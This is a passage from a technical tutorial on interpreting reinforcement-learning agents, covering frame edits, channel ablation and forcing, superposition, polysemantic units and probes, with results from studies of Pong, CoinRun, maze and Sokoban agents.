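All four frames in the stack have to change together. If the ball moves only in the newest frame, it seems to jump, and a channel that responds to motion may go quiet or respond to the jump itself. Since the 2015 pipeline merges two consecutive emulator frames into each frame it keeps, one stack depends on eight emulator frames. If the ball should end at position $p$ with a velocity of $v$ per emulator frame, its position $\tau$ frames earlier is

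$$p(\tau) = p - \tau v, \qquad \tau = 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13$$

A ball that moves two columns per frame covers 26 columns in that time. If it would have hit a wall or a paddle on the way, the analyst has to add the bounce or skip that placement.

The analyst can also change the game instead of the picture, by saving the emulator's state, writing a new ball position into memory and letting the emulator draw the following frames. These pictures are genuine, but other objects react to the edit. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle starts to follow the new ball. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters something else that matters. Painting on the pixels avoids this but can produce pictures that the game would never draw.

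If an edit outside a convolutional unit's receptive field changes the unit's activation, either the editing code or the assumed padding is wrong.

### Response curves

The analyst can now move the ball alone over a grid of positions and record the unit's activation at each one. To keep the result from depending on one particular screen, she repeats this on $N$ recorded stacks and takes the average:

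$$R(p) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} a\big(x_n[p]\big)$$

Here $x_n[p]$ is the $n$-th stack with the ball moved to $p$, and $a$ is the unit's activation. Testing a 40 by 40 grid of positions on 50 stacks takes 80,000 passes through the network, which a graphics card can finish in minutes. A plot of $R$ against the ball's position is the unit's response curve.

If a dense unit's activation curve slopes steadily, the activation follows the ball's coordinate. If the curve has a hump, the unit responds to the ball in one region. For a channel, the peak's row and column need to be plotted separately from its height. The height of a third-layer peak often ripples with a period of eight pixels, because moving the ball eight pixels lines it up with the same weights again, one cell further along. The ripple therefore doesn't mean that the channel is tuned to certain columns.

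She can then keep the ball still and move the opponent's paddle. Unlike recorded games, edited frames can combine any ball height with any paddle height. If the activation varies by 6 when the ball moves and by 0.5 when the paddle moves, the unit is responding mainly to the ball. Averaging over stacks can hide some responses. For example, a unit that is active only when the ball is level with the paddle will have a nearly flat average curve if the paddle's height differs from stack to stack. Plotting a few stacks separately can reveal such responses.

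Combining positions freely can produce frames that are rare in play, such as one with the ball at the top of the screen and the opponent's paddle at the bottom. The unit's response to such a frame may differ from anything that happens in a real game. This is less of a concern if the curve has the same shape for placements close to recorded ones.

### Erasing the ball and changing the digits

Erasing the ball is easy in Pong because the background is plain. The edited frames also resemble frames from training, which included screens without a ball after every point. If the activation doesn't fall when the ball disappears from all four frames, the unit wasn't responding to the ball.

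If erasing the ball does lower the activation, the unit may still respond to any small bright object, as the invented channel 23 in the earlier example might. To test this, the analyst can replace the ball with other shapes, such as a dot that stays still in all four frames, a dot twice as large, or a short bar with the same number of bright pixels. As a control, the analyst can also erase a ball-sized piece of a paddle inside the unit's patch. If that lowers the activation just as much, the unit is probably responding to brightness.

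To test for the score, the analyst copies digits from other recorded frames into all four frames of the stack and leaves the rest of the screen unchanged. During a game of Pong, each side has between 0 and 20 points, so there are 441 possible scores. If a unit tracks one side's points, its activation should rise steadily from 0 to 20. If it responds to the brightness of the digits, an 8 will excite it more than a 1 and probably more than an 11. If its activation jumps between 9 and 10 and is otherwise flat, it is responding to the presence of a second digit.

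In Breakout, the analyst can use the same kind of edit to test whether a unit responds to the printed score or to the missing bricks. They change the digits without changing the wall, then remove bricks without changing the digits.

### What researchers learned from edited games

Atrey and colleagues edited games to test claims that other researchers had drawn from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that matter most to a network's output. They collected 46 such claims from 11 papers, of which 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour but only three came with any further experiment. They trained agents with A2C, using the convolutional architecture of the 2015 DQN, and ran them in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the user set the game's state.

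In Breakout, the tunnel through the bricks was often bright on the saliency maps, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, tunnel included. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right, and moving the ball and paddle too didn't restore the original pattern. So the response depended on where the tunnel was. A channel that seems to detect the tunnel in recorded games could also depend on its position, and the recordings might not reveal this because an agent that plays the same game repeatedly digs in the same place.

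Their second test is closer to the search for a score unit. In Amidar, a game about covering a maze while avoiding enemies, the printed score was often as salient as the player's own character. They changed only this score, in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number just as often
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and making it count down.

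All four edits to the score changed the reward that the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. Since nothing else had changed, the network must have been using the digits. But the edits barely affected the score's salience, and changes in salience correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so a heatmap could not have shown which edits would hurt the agent.

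It is less clear what the agent used the digits for. Atrey and colleagues suggest that, because Amidar is deterministic, the agent may have memorised which action goes with which score. It would then be using the digits to keep track of its place in a fixed route. A unit could therefore respond to particular scores without its activation rising as the score rises, and an analyst looking only for a correlation with the score would miss it.

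In the third test, a human viewer's expectations made enemies close to the player look more salient. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and salience was weak for every enemy, positive for some and negative for others. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

The same care is necessary with the ball. A Q-network could achieve a high score while relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a shortcut that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found in their Pong agent.

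To test whether a Q-network takes the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, the analyst can hide the paddle or hold it still while the ball moves normally. If the Q-values then stop following the ball, the network was using the paddle. Holding the paddle at a common height is the milder edit, because the network was never trained on Pong screens without an opponent. A unit whose response curve is steep for the paddle and flat for the ball is a natural place to look for the shortcut, but the analyst must edit the unit to show that the network uses it.

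### Switching a channel off

To edit an activation, the analyst runs the network up to the chosen layer, replaces some of the values and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The weights and the frame stay the same. The main choice is what to put in place of the old values:

| Edit | New values | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero everywhere | Whether the network needs the unit's output | Zero may be a value the unit never takes |
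| Mean ablation | The average over many frames | Whether the network needs the output to vary | The average map may never occur |
| Resampling | The values from another frame | Whether wrong information misleads the network | The result depends on the frame chosen |
| Forcing | A high value at a chosen cell | Whether the unit can change the output | A value that is too high can have effects it never has in play |
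| Moving the spot | The same peak at another cell | Whether the network uses the position | Other channels still show the old position |

The effect is simplest to calculate for a dense unit, because the last layer of a standard DQN only adds up weighted activations. If unit $j$ has activation $h_j$ and its weight to action $a$ is $w_{aj}$, replacing $h_j$ with $h_j'$ changes the Q-value by exactly

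$$\Delta Q(a) = w_{aj}\,(h_j' - h_j)$$

Suppose a unit's activation is always between 3 and 5, with an average of 4, and its weight is 2 for "up" and 0 for "down". Zeroing the unit lowers "up" relative to "down" by between 6 and 10 in every frame, which could stop the agent from ever moving up. Setting it to its average, 4, changes the difference by at most 2. Mean ablation is the better choice here because most of the damage from zeroing comes from removing a constant, and we learn little from that about the information the unit carries.

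For a ball channel, a map of zeros is usually a more realistic replacement than the average map. Most cells of the channel's map are zero in any one frame, so a map of zeros resembles the one for a screen without a ball, which is a normal situation. The average map has low values across the whole screen, because the ball has been everywhere at some point, and no single frame produces that pattern.

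Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) used both kinds of ablation on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their network is recurrent. It has three convolutional layers with 32 hidden channels each, runs them three times per move and carries their contents over to the next move. It was trained with an actor-critic method, so it outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. Most of these are active on squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction.

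In one experiment, researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture and the remaining channels. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing more channels should do more damage anyway, so they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels clearly matter more, although this comparison matches only the number of channels, not how active they are.

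They used mean ablation to find which parts of the network they could ignore. Holding one of the memory-controlling gates at its average reduced performance by only 2.7%, while doing the same to the hidden channels left the agent unable to solve any level. A feedforward DQN has no memory to erase, so an analyst has to choose between the edits in the table.

### What to measure and what to compare it with

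An ablation can change the Q-values, the chosen action and the game score, but these don't always change together. If a dense unit has the same weight for every action, removing it shifts all the Q-values equally and never changes which is highest. A unit that follows the score or the expected reward may well have equal weights like these. Without it, the network would predict rewards less accurately, but the agent would play exactly as well.

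The analyst should report the change in the average Q-value separately from the changes in the differences between actions' Q-values. Both are quick to compute on recorded frames, as is the share of frames in which the highest-valued action changes. In Pong, some changes of action don't affect play, because the fire button does nothing during a rally, so "up" does the same as "up and fire". It makes sense to merge such actions before counting the changes.

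The game score matters most, but it is the noisiest measure and takes many full games per channel to estimate. An agent can change its action in a third of all frames and still win if the ball was far away each time. It can also lose a point by changing one action at the wrong moment. A practical approach is to screen all channels on recorded frames first, including the moments just before the ball reaches the paddle, and then play full games only with the channels that the screening picks out.

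Every result needs a comparison with other channels, because removing almost any active channel does some harm and removing a dormant one does none. If the ball channel is among the most active in its layer, comparing it with randomly chosen channels will exaggerate its importance. A fairer control uses channels from the same layer with similar average activity and variation. If removing the ball channel lowers the Pong score by 12 points and removing equally active channels lowers it by 8 to 15, the size of the loss doesn't show that the channel's link to the ball matters.

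### How much damage trained agents tolerate

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, measured how much performance agents lose when parts of their networks are removed. The networks have two dense layers of 400 and 300 units and no convolutional layers. They take numerical descriptions of the state instead of pixels and output a continuous control signal. Meyes and colleagues trained the agents with DDPG, which trains one network to act and another to judge its actions, on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and balancing a pole on a cart.

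They zeroed between 5% and 90% of a layer at a time, sliding a window of neighbouring units along the layer in steps of ten. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally did little harm. In the pendulum task, removing up to a third of the second layer made little difference on average. But in both tasks with a cart, removing a small part of the second layer sharply reduced the reward. Some ablations raised the reward above that of the undamaged network.

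Removing a window of 20 units, or 5% of the first layer, usually made little difference on the cart swing-up task, but removing units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289 made the agent fail. An average over all windows would hide these failures. The experiment doesn't identify which units in those two windows were responsible, because the order of units in a dense layer is arbitrary, so neighbours have no more in common than any other units.

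Meyes and colleagues suggest that the harmless ablations removed units that were either unused or duplicated by others. The difference matters for working out what a unit does, but removing the unit alone can't show which explanation is right. Their suggestion that the first layer represents the swing-up and the second the control of the cart is more speculative, since it rests on comparing three tasks.

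An experiment with the game CoinRun removed features that detect specific objects. The agent is the one that hit a buzzsaw hidden behind an enemy, and the researchers who explained that collision also edited its weights. The network has five convolutional layers followed by dense ones, receives a single colour frame and learned with PPO. In the third convolutional layer, the researchers had found combinations of channels that respond to particular objects. They changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored one combination $v$, by multiplying them with

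$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since each combination consisted almost entirely of one channel, this was nearly the same as zeroing that channel. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and counted the causes of failure:

| Cause of failure | Original network | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
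| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Breaking the failures down by object makes this much stronger evidence than a drop in the total score. Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent fail at buzzsaws 34 times as often and at nothing else, so the edit can't simply have damaged the network in general. (The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies in the last column may be due to enemies that turned round.)

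The researchers also edited the frames. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed because of them in 32.2% of levels. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in failures caused by hiding the buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. An analyst can make the same comparison in Pong by dividing the extra points lost when the ball channel is removed by the extra points lost when the ball is hidden. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the number of points lost need not rise in proportion to how much of the ball the network misses.

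### Forcing a channel on and moving its active spot

Ablating a channel tests whether the network depends on it, while forcing its activation tests whether it can steer the network. Forcing also allows a more specific prediction. If a channel marks an object's position, activating it at a false position should make the agent act as though the object were there.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested this on an agent trained with PPO to find cheese in a maze. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and takes one colour image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

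About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels with maps of 16 by 16 cells. Mini and colleagues looked at the maps and found 11 channels whose active spot followed the cheese. They then set a single cell in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations alone. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't always work, and it was less effective for places far from the route to the top right corner. They tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze.

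To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every reachable square in turn and calculated how likely the agent was to follow the direct path there:

$$P = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$, and the root makes paths of different lengths comparable. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either. As in CoinRun, the comparison with an edited picture shows that the channels carry only part of the network's information about the object.

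Mini and colleagues also replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze. At squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, this changed the agent's preferred action in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the replacement should have had no effect when the cheese was in the same place.

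In a separate test on 30 mazes, they compared these channels with 11 random ones and measured the average change in the action probabilities:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position makes a difference only for the cheese channels, as expected. But replacing those channels has a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese hasn't moved, so about 0.9 of the 1.26 percentage points come from something other than its position. Without the same-place column, all 1.26 points would have looked like an effect of the cheese's position.

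Moving the spot can require correcting for an offset. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many Sokoban channels mark a square one or two away from the one they refer to, and they estimated the shift for each channel. They then tested on 10,000 moves whether editing channels could make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. This worked 86% of the time with the channels for the paths of boxes, 53% with those for the agent's own path, and over 98% with those that hold just the next action. They attribute the 53% to the test including moves when the agent was pushing a box, because its own path channels matter only when it isn't. The next-action channels are close to the output, so their high success rate is less surprising.

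The analyst can take the replacement map from edited frames. She moves the ball eight pixels to the right in all four frames, runs the network, and copies only the ball channel's new map into the run on the original frames. This way she doesn't have to guess the spot's brightness or shape. She can also compare the change in Q-values from moving the ball in the frames, $\Delta Q_{\text{frame}}$, with the change from copying the map, $\Delta Q_{\text{channel}}$. If the two agree across actions and frames, the channel carries most of the information about the ball's position that the network uses. If $\Delta Q_{\text{channel}}$ is close to zero, the network gets the position from elsewhere.

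### How ablation misleads

The partial effects in CoinRun and the maze are what one would expect if several channels carry the same information, which is when ablating one channel at a time is most misleading. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses this problem for networks whose components add their contributions to a shared total. The paper is about transformers, but the last layer of a DQN also adds up contributions.

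Suppose $Q(\text{up}) - Q(\text{down})$ is −2 plus the contributions of two dense units. Each contributes 3 when the ball is high and 0 when it is low. The difference is +4 for a high ball, so the agent moves up, and −2 for a low ball, so it moves down.

- Removing one unit leaves +1 for the high ball and −2 for the low one. The agent's choices don't change, and the same is true of the other unit, so both seem useless.
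- Copying one unit's value from the high-ball frame into the low-ball frame gives +1, and the agent moves up. Either unit now seems to control the action by itself.
- Removing both gives −2 in both frames, and the agent always moves down.

The tests disagree because they measure different quantities. Khemais shows that copying a value changes the total by the difference between the unit's contributions in the two frames, while removing the unit (ablation) changes it by the contribution in one frame, so the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. Ablation understates the importance of duplicated units, and copying can overstate it. Khemais also cites research on language models which found that later layers can partly compensate for a missing earlier layer by changing their behaviour.

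Removing channels in groups can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. The analyst ranks the third-layer channels by how well they match the ball, then removes the best one, the best two, the best three and so on. If the agent plays normally without the first two but fails when the third is also removed, each of the three could probably compensate for the loss of the others. Larger groups also do more general damage, so each needs a control group of the same size and activity. Testing all 2,016 pairs of third-layer channels is feasible on recorded frames but barely feasible in full games.

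Zeroing can also make a unit look more important than it is, by producing activations that never occur in play. The later layers learned from normal activations, so there is no reason to expect sensible output from abnormal ones. Checking whether the new value lies within the unit's recorded range is a simple precaution. If zeroing a channel ruins the agent's play but replacing its map with one from a random frame barely affects it, the damage came from the abnormal value and not from the loss of information.

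Over a full game, an edit that changes how the agent plays also changes the screens it receives. One bad move may leave the paddle in a corner where the trained agent never goes, and the agent may then lose several points for reasons unrelated to the missing channel. To limit this, the analyst can start from emulator states saved shortly before the ball reaches the paddle, play the next second with and without the edit, and count how often each version returns the ball.

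## Why one unit is often not one feature

An analyst who records, scores and edits one channel at a time assumes that the network keeps each piece of information in its own channel. But the network might spread the ball's position over twenty units, or use one unit for both the ball and something unrelated. In either case, the analyst could measure single units correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

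### Why start with single units

The activations of a layer are a list of numbers that define a point in a space with one axis per unit. If the network represents a feature such as "ball on the left" linearly, the feature is a direction in that space, and the point moves further in that direction as the feature becomes stronger. A feature has its own unit in the special case where its direction runs along one axis.

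*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this special case. If a layer only added up weighted inputs, one could rotate its activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's behavior, so the axes would have no special meaning. The ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately.

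Suppose that "ball" adds 1 to each of two units, while "paddle" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Without a ReLU, the next layer could easily tell them apart, because the two directions are at right angles. A ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so a frame with both objects gives the same output, (2, 0), as a paddle twice as strong. Giving each feature its own unit avoids this problem. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of a layer with a ReLU a privileged basis, and they stress that it encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

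At least in classifiers of photographs, single units are a better place to look for features than arbitrary mixtures of units. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer at random, the number of distinct detectors fell by 80%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that removing single units had more specialised effects than removing random directions.

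### Three features in two units

Many units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so each feature slightly activates others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Its example is a small network trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

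An invented example from Seaquest shows how this could mislead an analyst. Two third-layer units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, cover the same patch of the screen. The player's submarine activates only the first, a fish only the second, and an enemy submarine both. Three units in the dense layer then recover the three objects:

| In the patch | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Player: ReLU$(h_1-h_2)$ | Fish: ReLU$(h_2-h_1)$ | Enemy: ReLU$(h_1+h_2-1)$ |
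|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player's submarine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy submarine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player's submarine and fish | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Enemy submarines appear only later in the game, so in a recording of the opening minutes, $h_1$ looks like a perfect detector of the player's submarine and $h_2$ like a perfect fish detector. Top patches, the AUC and erasing the object would all support these interpretations. Later frames are needed to see that both units also respond to something else.

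In the last row, superposition makes the network mistake a submarine next to a fish for an enemy submarine. If the submarine and the fish each appear in the patch in 5% of frames, independently of each other, they appear together in one frame in 400, compared with one in four if each appears in half the frames. Superposition is therefore most likely for features that are rarely present.

Sharing units this way also depends on a ReLU after the shared units. Third-layer units feed into a dense layer that applies one, but a standard DQN computes its Q-values as plain weighted sums of the dense units. If the three objects shared two dense units in the same way, an enemy submarine's effect on every Q-value would have to equal the combined effects of the player's submarine and a fish, which would rarely be useful. Superposition is therefore less plausible in the last dense layer than in the convolutional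 layers.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

One channel can also represent two things unambiguously if they appear in different parts of the frame. The CoinRun agent from the earlier buzzsaw-blinding experiment receives its own speed as shaded squares in the top left corner of each frame. The researchers found that a feature that responds strongly to coins also responds to the horizontal-speed square when it is white. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so the later layers can use position to distinguish the two.

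The same could happen in Pong. A channel could respond to both the ball and the digits with little confusion, because the digits are always at the top and the dense layer has a separate weight for every position. An ordinary list of top patches shows only the strongest response overall, so to check for such channels, the CoinRun researchers picked the frame with the strongest activation at each position in the feature map.

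It is doubtful that a network for a simple Atari game has too many features to fit. Norton estimates that about five variables describe the state of Pong, 15 to 25 that of Breakout and over 40 that of Space Invaders. Even so, agents with trainable filters used 58 to 64 of the 64 units in their first dense layer to play Pong. Norton also measured how many directions the activity really occupies, using the participation ratio:

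$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions vary equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. In Breakout agents with trainable filters, about 51 units were active in the first dense layer, but the ratio for the activations after the second dense layer was only about 3.6.

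This looks like the opposite of superposition, with a few quantities spread over many units. Each unit would then represent part of a quantity rather than several features, and its trace may correlate with the ball only as well as the traces of dozens of other units. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the network may turn five variables into many features, such as "ball about to pass the paddle", and a rarely active feature adds little variance.

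*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can assign several features to one unit by accident, even when units outnumber features. So a polysemantic unit in a Q-network isn't proof of superposition.

### Different recordings, different meanings

In the Seaquest example, a narrow recording hid one of a unit's meanings. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily this happens with a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. The sentences with the highest values for one of these numbers, neuron 221, followed a different pattern in each source of text, so someone who checked only one source could have labelled the neuron confidently and missed the other patterns. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning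 of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking something out of a bag or pocket.

To measure how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen them. Two annotators judged each set:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
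|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to each collection being narrow and partly to similar sentences lying close together in the model's activation space. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often close together and have something in common. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

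The problem could be worse with game frames, which resemble each other far more than sentences do. Even a random mixture of channels may have top frames that all show the ball in the upper left. An analyst can repeat the annotation experiment with sets of frames, without telling the annotators whether each set contains the top frames of a real channel, the top frames of a random mixture or frames chosen at random. It also makes sense to search separate recordings, such as expert play, random play and the second wall in Breakout, and to keep only the labels that hold in all of them.

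The finding that neurons did no better than random directions may not carry over to a DQN, because those neurons belong to a type of layer that, according to Elhage and colleagues, has no privileged basis. Convolutional layers do have one, and their units did better than random directions in the experiments on photographs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions with a stable meaning by looking beyond the top ten sentences. They sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, but chance would almost never produce that.

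### Whether selective units matter more

Even a unit with one clear meaning may be unimportant to the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective units matter more than others in three image classifiers, the largest with 50 layers. They measured selectivity with the index that Gale and colleagues computed for the butterfly unit, using the class that activated each unit most. They then set each unit, or each whole feature map, to zero and measured how much the error on new images increased.

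Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in an 11-layer convolutional one, where the selective channels mattered less than the others. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later ones there was no relationship. (In the convolutional network, setting channels to their average did more damage than setting them to zero, so mean ablation isn't always the gentler edit.)

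Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, they removed a channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the ten channels that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by over 40 points on average, while removing random ones had almost no effect.

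They also tried to predict from a unit's selectivity for each class which class would suffer most if the unit were removed. The prediction was right 38% of the time on networks it hadn't been fitted to, which is far above chance with 365 classes. Selectivity is therefore some evidence of what a unit is for. How strong that evidence is remains less certain, because *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the correlation between selectivity and the largest drop in performance on any class as weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Many selective units were unimportant for every class.

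A ball channel in Pong could likewise seem unimportant on average and still decide the few frames before the ball reaches the paddle.

Ablation leaves another question open, which is whether a network needs to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, answered it for image classifiers by changing the training. They added the average selectivity index $\overline{SI}$ to the quantity that training minimises:

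$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\, \overline{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In an 18-layer network, a moderate penalty reduced the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut the index to 0.12 and left accuracy at its original level. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

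The networks could in theory have kept their selectivity but moved it from single units to mixtures of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks were classifying images with a less selective code.

Both experiments concern selectivity for classes, which are the network's final outputs. The ball in Pong is more like a wheel in a photograph. A unit that responds only to wheels helps to recognise ambulances, tow trucks and bicycles, so its class selectivity is low even though it detects a single feature. Morcos and colleagues say that they didn't measure selectivity for features. The equivalent test for a Q-network would be to penalise every channel whose activity depends on the ball's labelled position, and check whether the agent still learns to play.

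### Variety in training

Whether a network develops readable features at all may depend on how varied its training is. CoinRun generates a new layout for each level, and the researchers who studied the agent found that they needed many random levels to get any interpretable features. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops readable features for one kind of thing, such as colours or whole objects, if and only if that kind of thing varies enough during training. A network trained with little variety can memorise what to do instead of learning a general feature for buzzsaws or coins.

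Their own CoinRun agent fits this pattern. The game varies the positions of objects, and the layer that locates objects was the one with readable features. Colours and shapes hardly vary, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised particular colour combinations.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature kept to the same objects and whether its influence on the predicted reward made sense. The averages below combine both agents and both raters:

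| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range over agents and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so they can't be told apart by their training scores. For the agent trained on 100 levels, the predicted reward rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how long each level lasts. Its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

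The trend is large, but the raters disagreed widely about some agents. They could also partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the predicted reward, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers still call the hypothesis highly unproven.

An Atari agent trains on one fixed game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) imitated this by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels in other games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

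A Pong network can still have a ball channel. The submarine channel in Seaquest shows that training on a single game can produce a channel for a moving object. In Pong, the positions of the ball and paddles vary constantly, but the walls, the colours and the size of the ball never change. If the hypothesis is right, the network should have readable features for the ball's position but not for the walls, and its "ball" channel may respond to any pixel of the right brightness.

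Memorisation also affects ablation. Morcos and colleagues trained some classifiers on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these classifiers lost accuracy faster than the others as units were removed. If the same is true of an agent that has memorised a route through a deterministic game, removing one unit may ruin its play even though the unit represents no object.

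### Probes and matrix factorisation

If features don't line up with units, the analyst can look for directions instead. With labels, the simplest way is a linear probe, written here for a numerical label $y$:

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ are the direction, and a single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight. A probe can recover all three objects in the Seaquest example if only one is in the patch. The player's submarine is present when $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 0.5, and an enemy submarine is present when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.5.

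To see how many units it takes to predict the ball's position, an analyst can compare the full probe's $R^2$ on new games with that of the best single unit, the best two, the best five and so on. If the full probe reaches 0.88, a single unit that reaches 0.85 is a good summary, whereas a score of 0.3 would mean the information is spread across units. But a probe finds only what the analyst has labelled, and it can succeed on information that the network never uses, or even on a random network.

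Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) needs no labels. The analyst puts the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. With 5,000 frames, the third layer of a DQN gives 245,000 rows and 64 columns. The method then looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers whose product is close to $A$:

$$A \approx UV, \qquad U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0$$

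Each row of $V$ is a group of channels that tend to be active together, and $U$ gives the strength of each group at each position. Since no entry in either matrix is negative, the groups can't cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret as parts of a picture.

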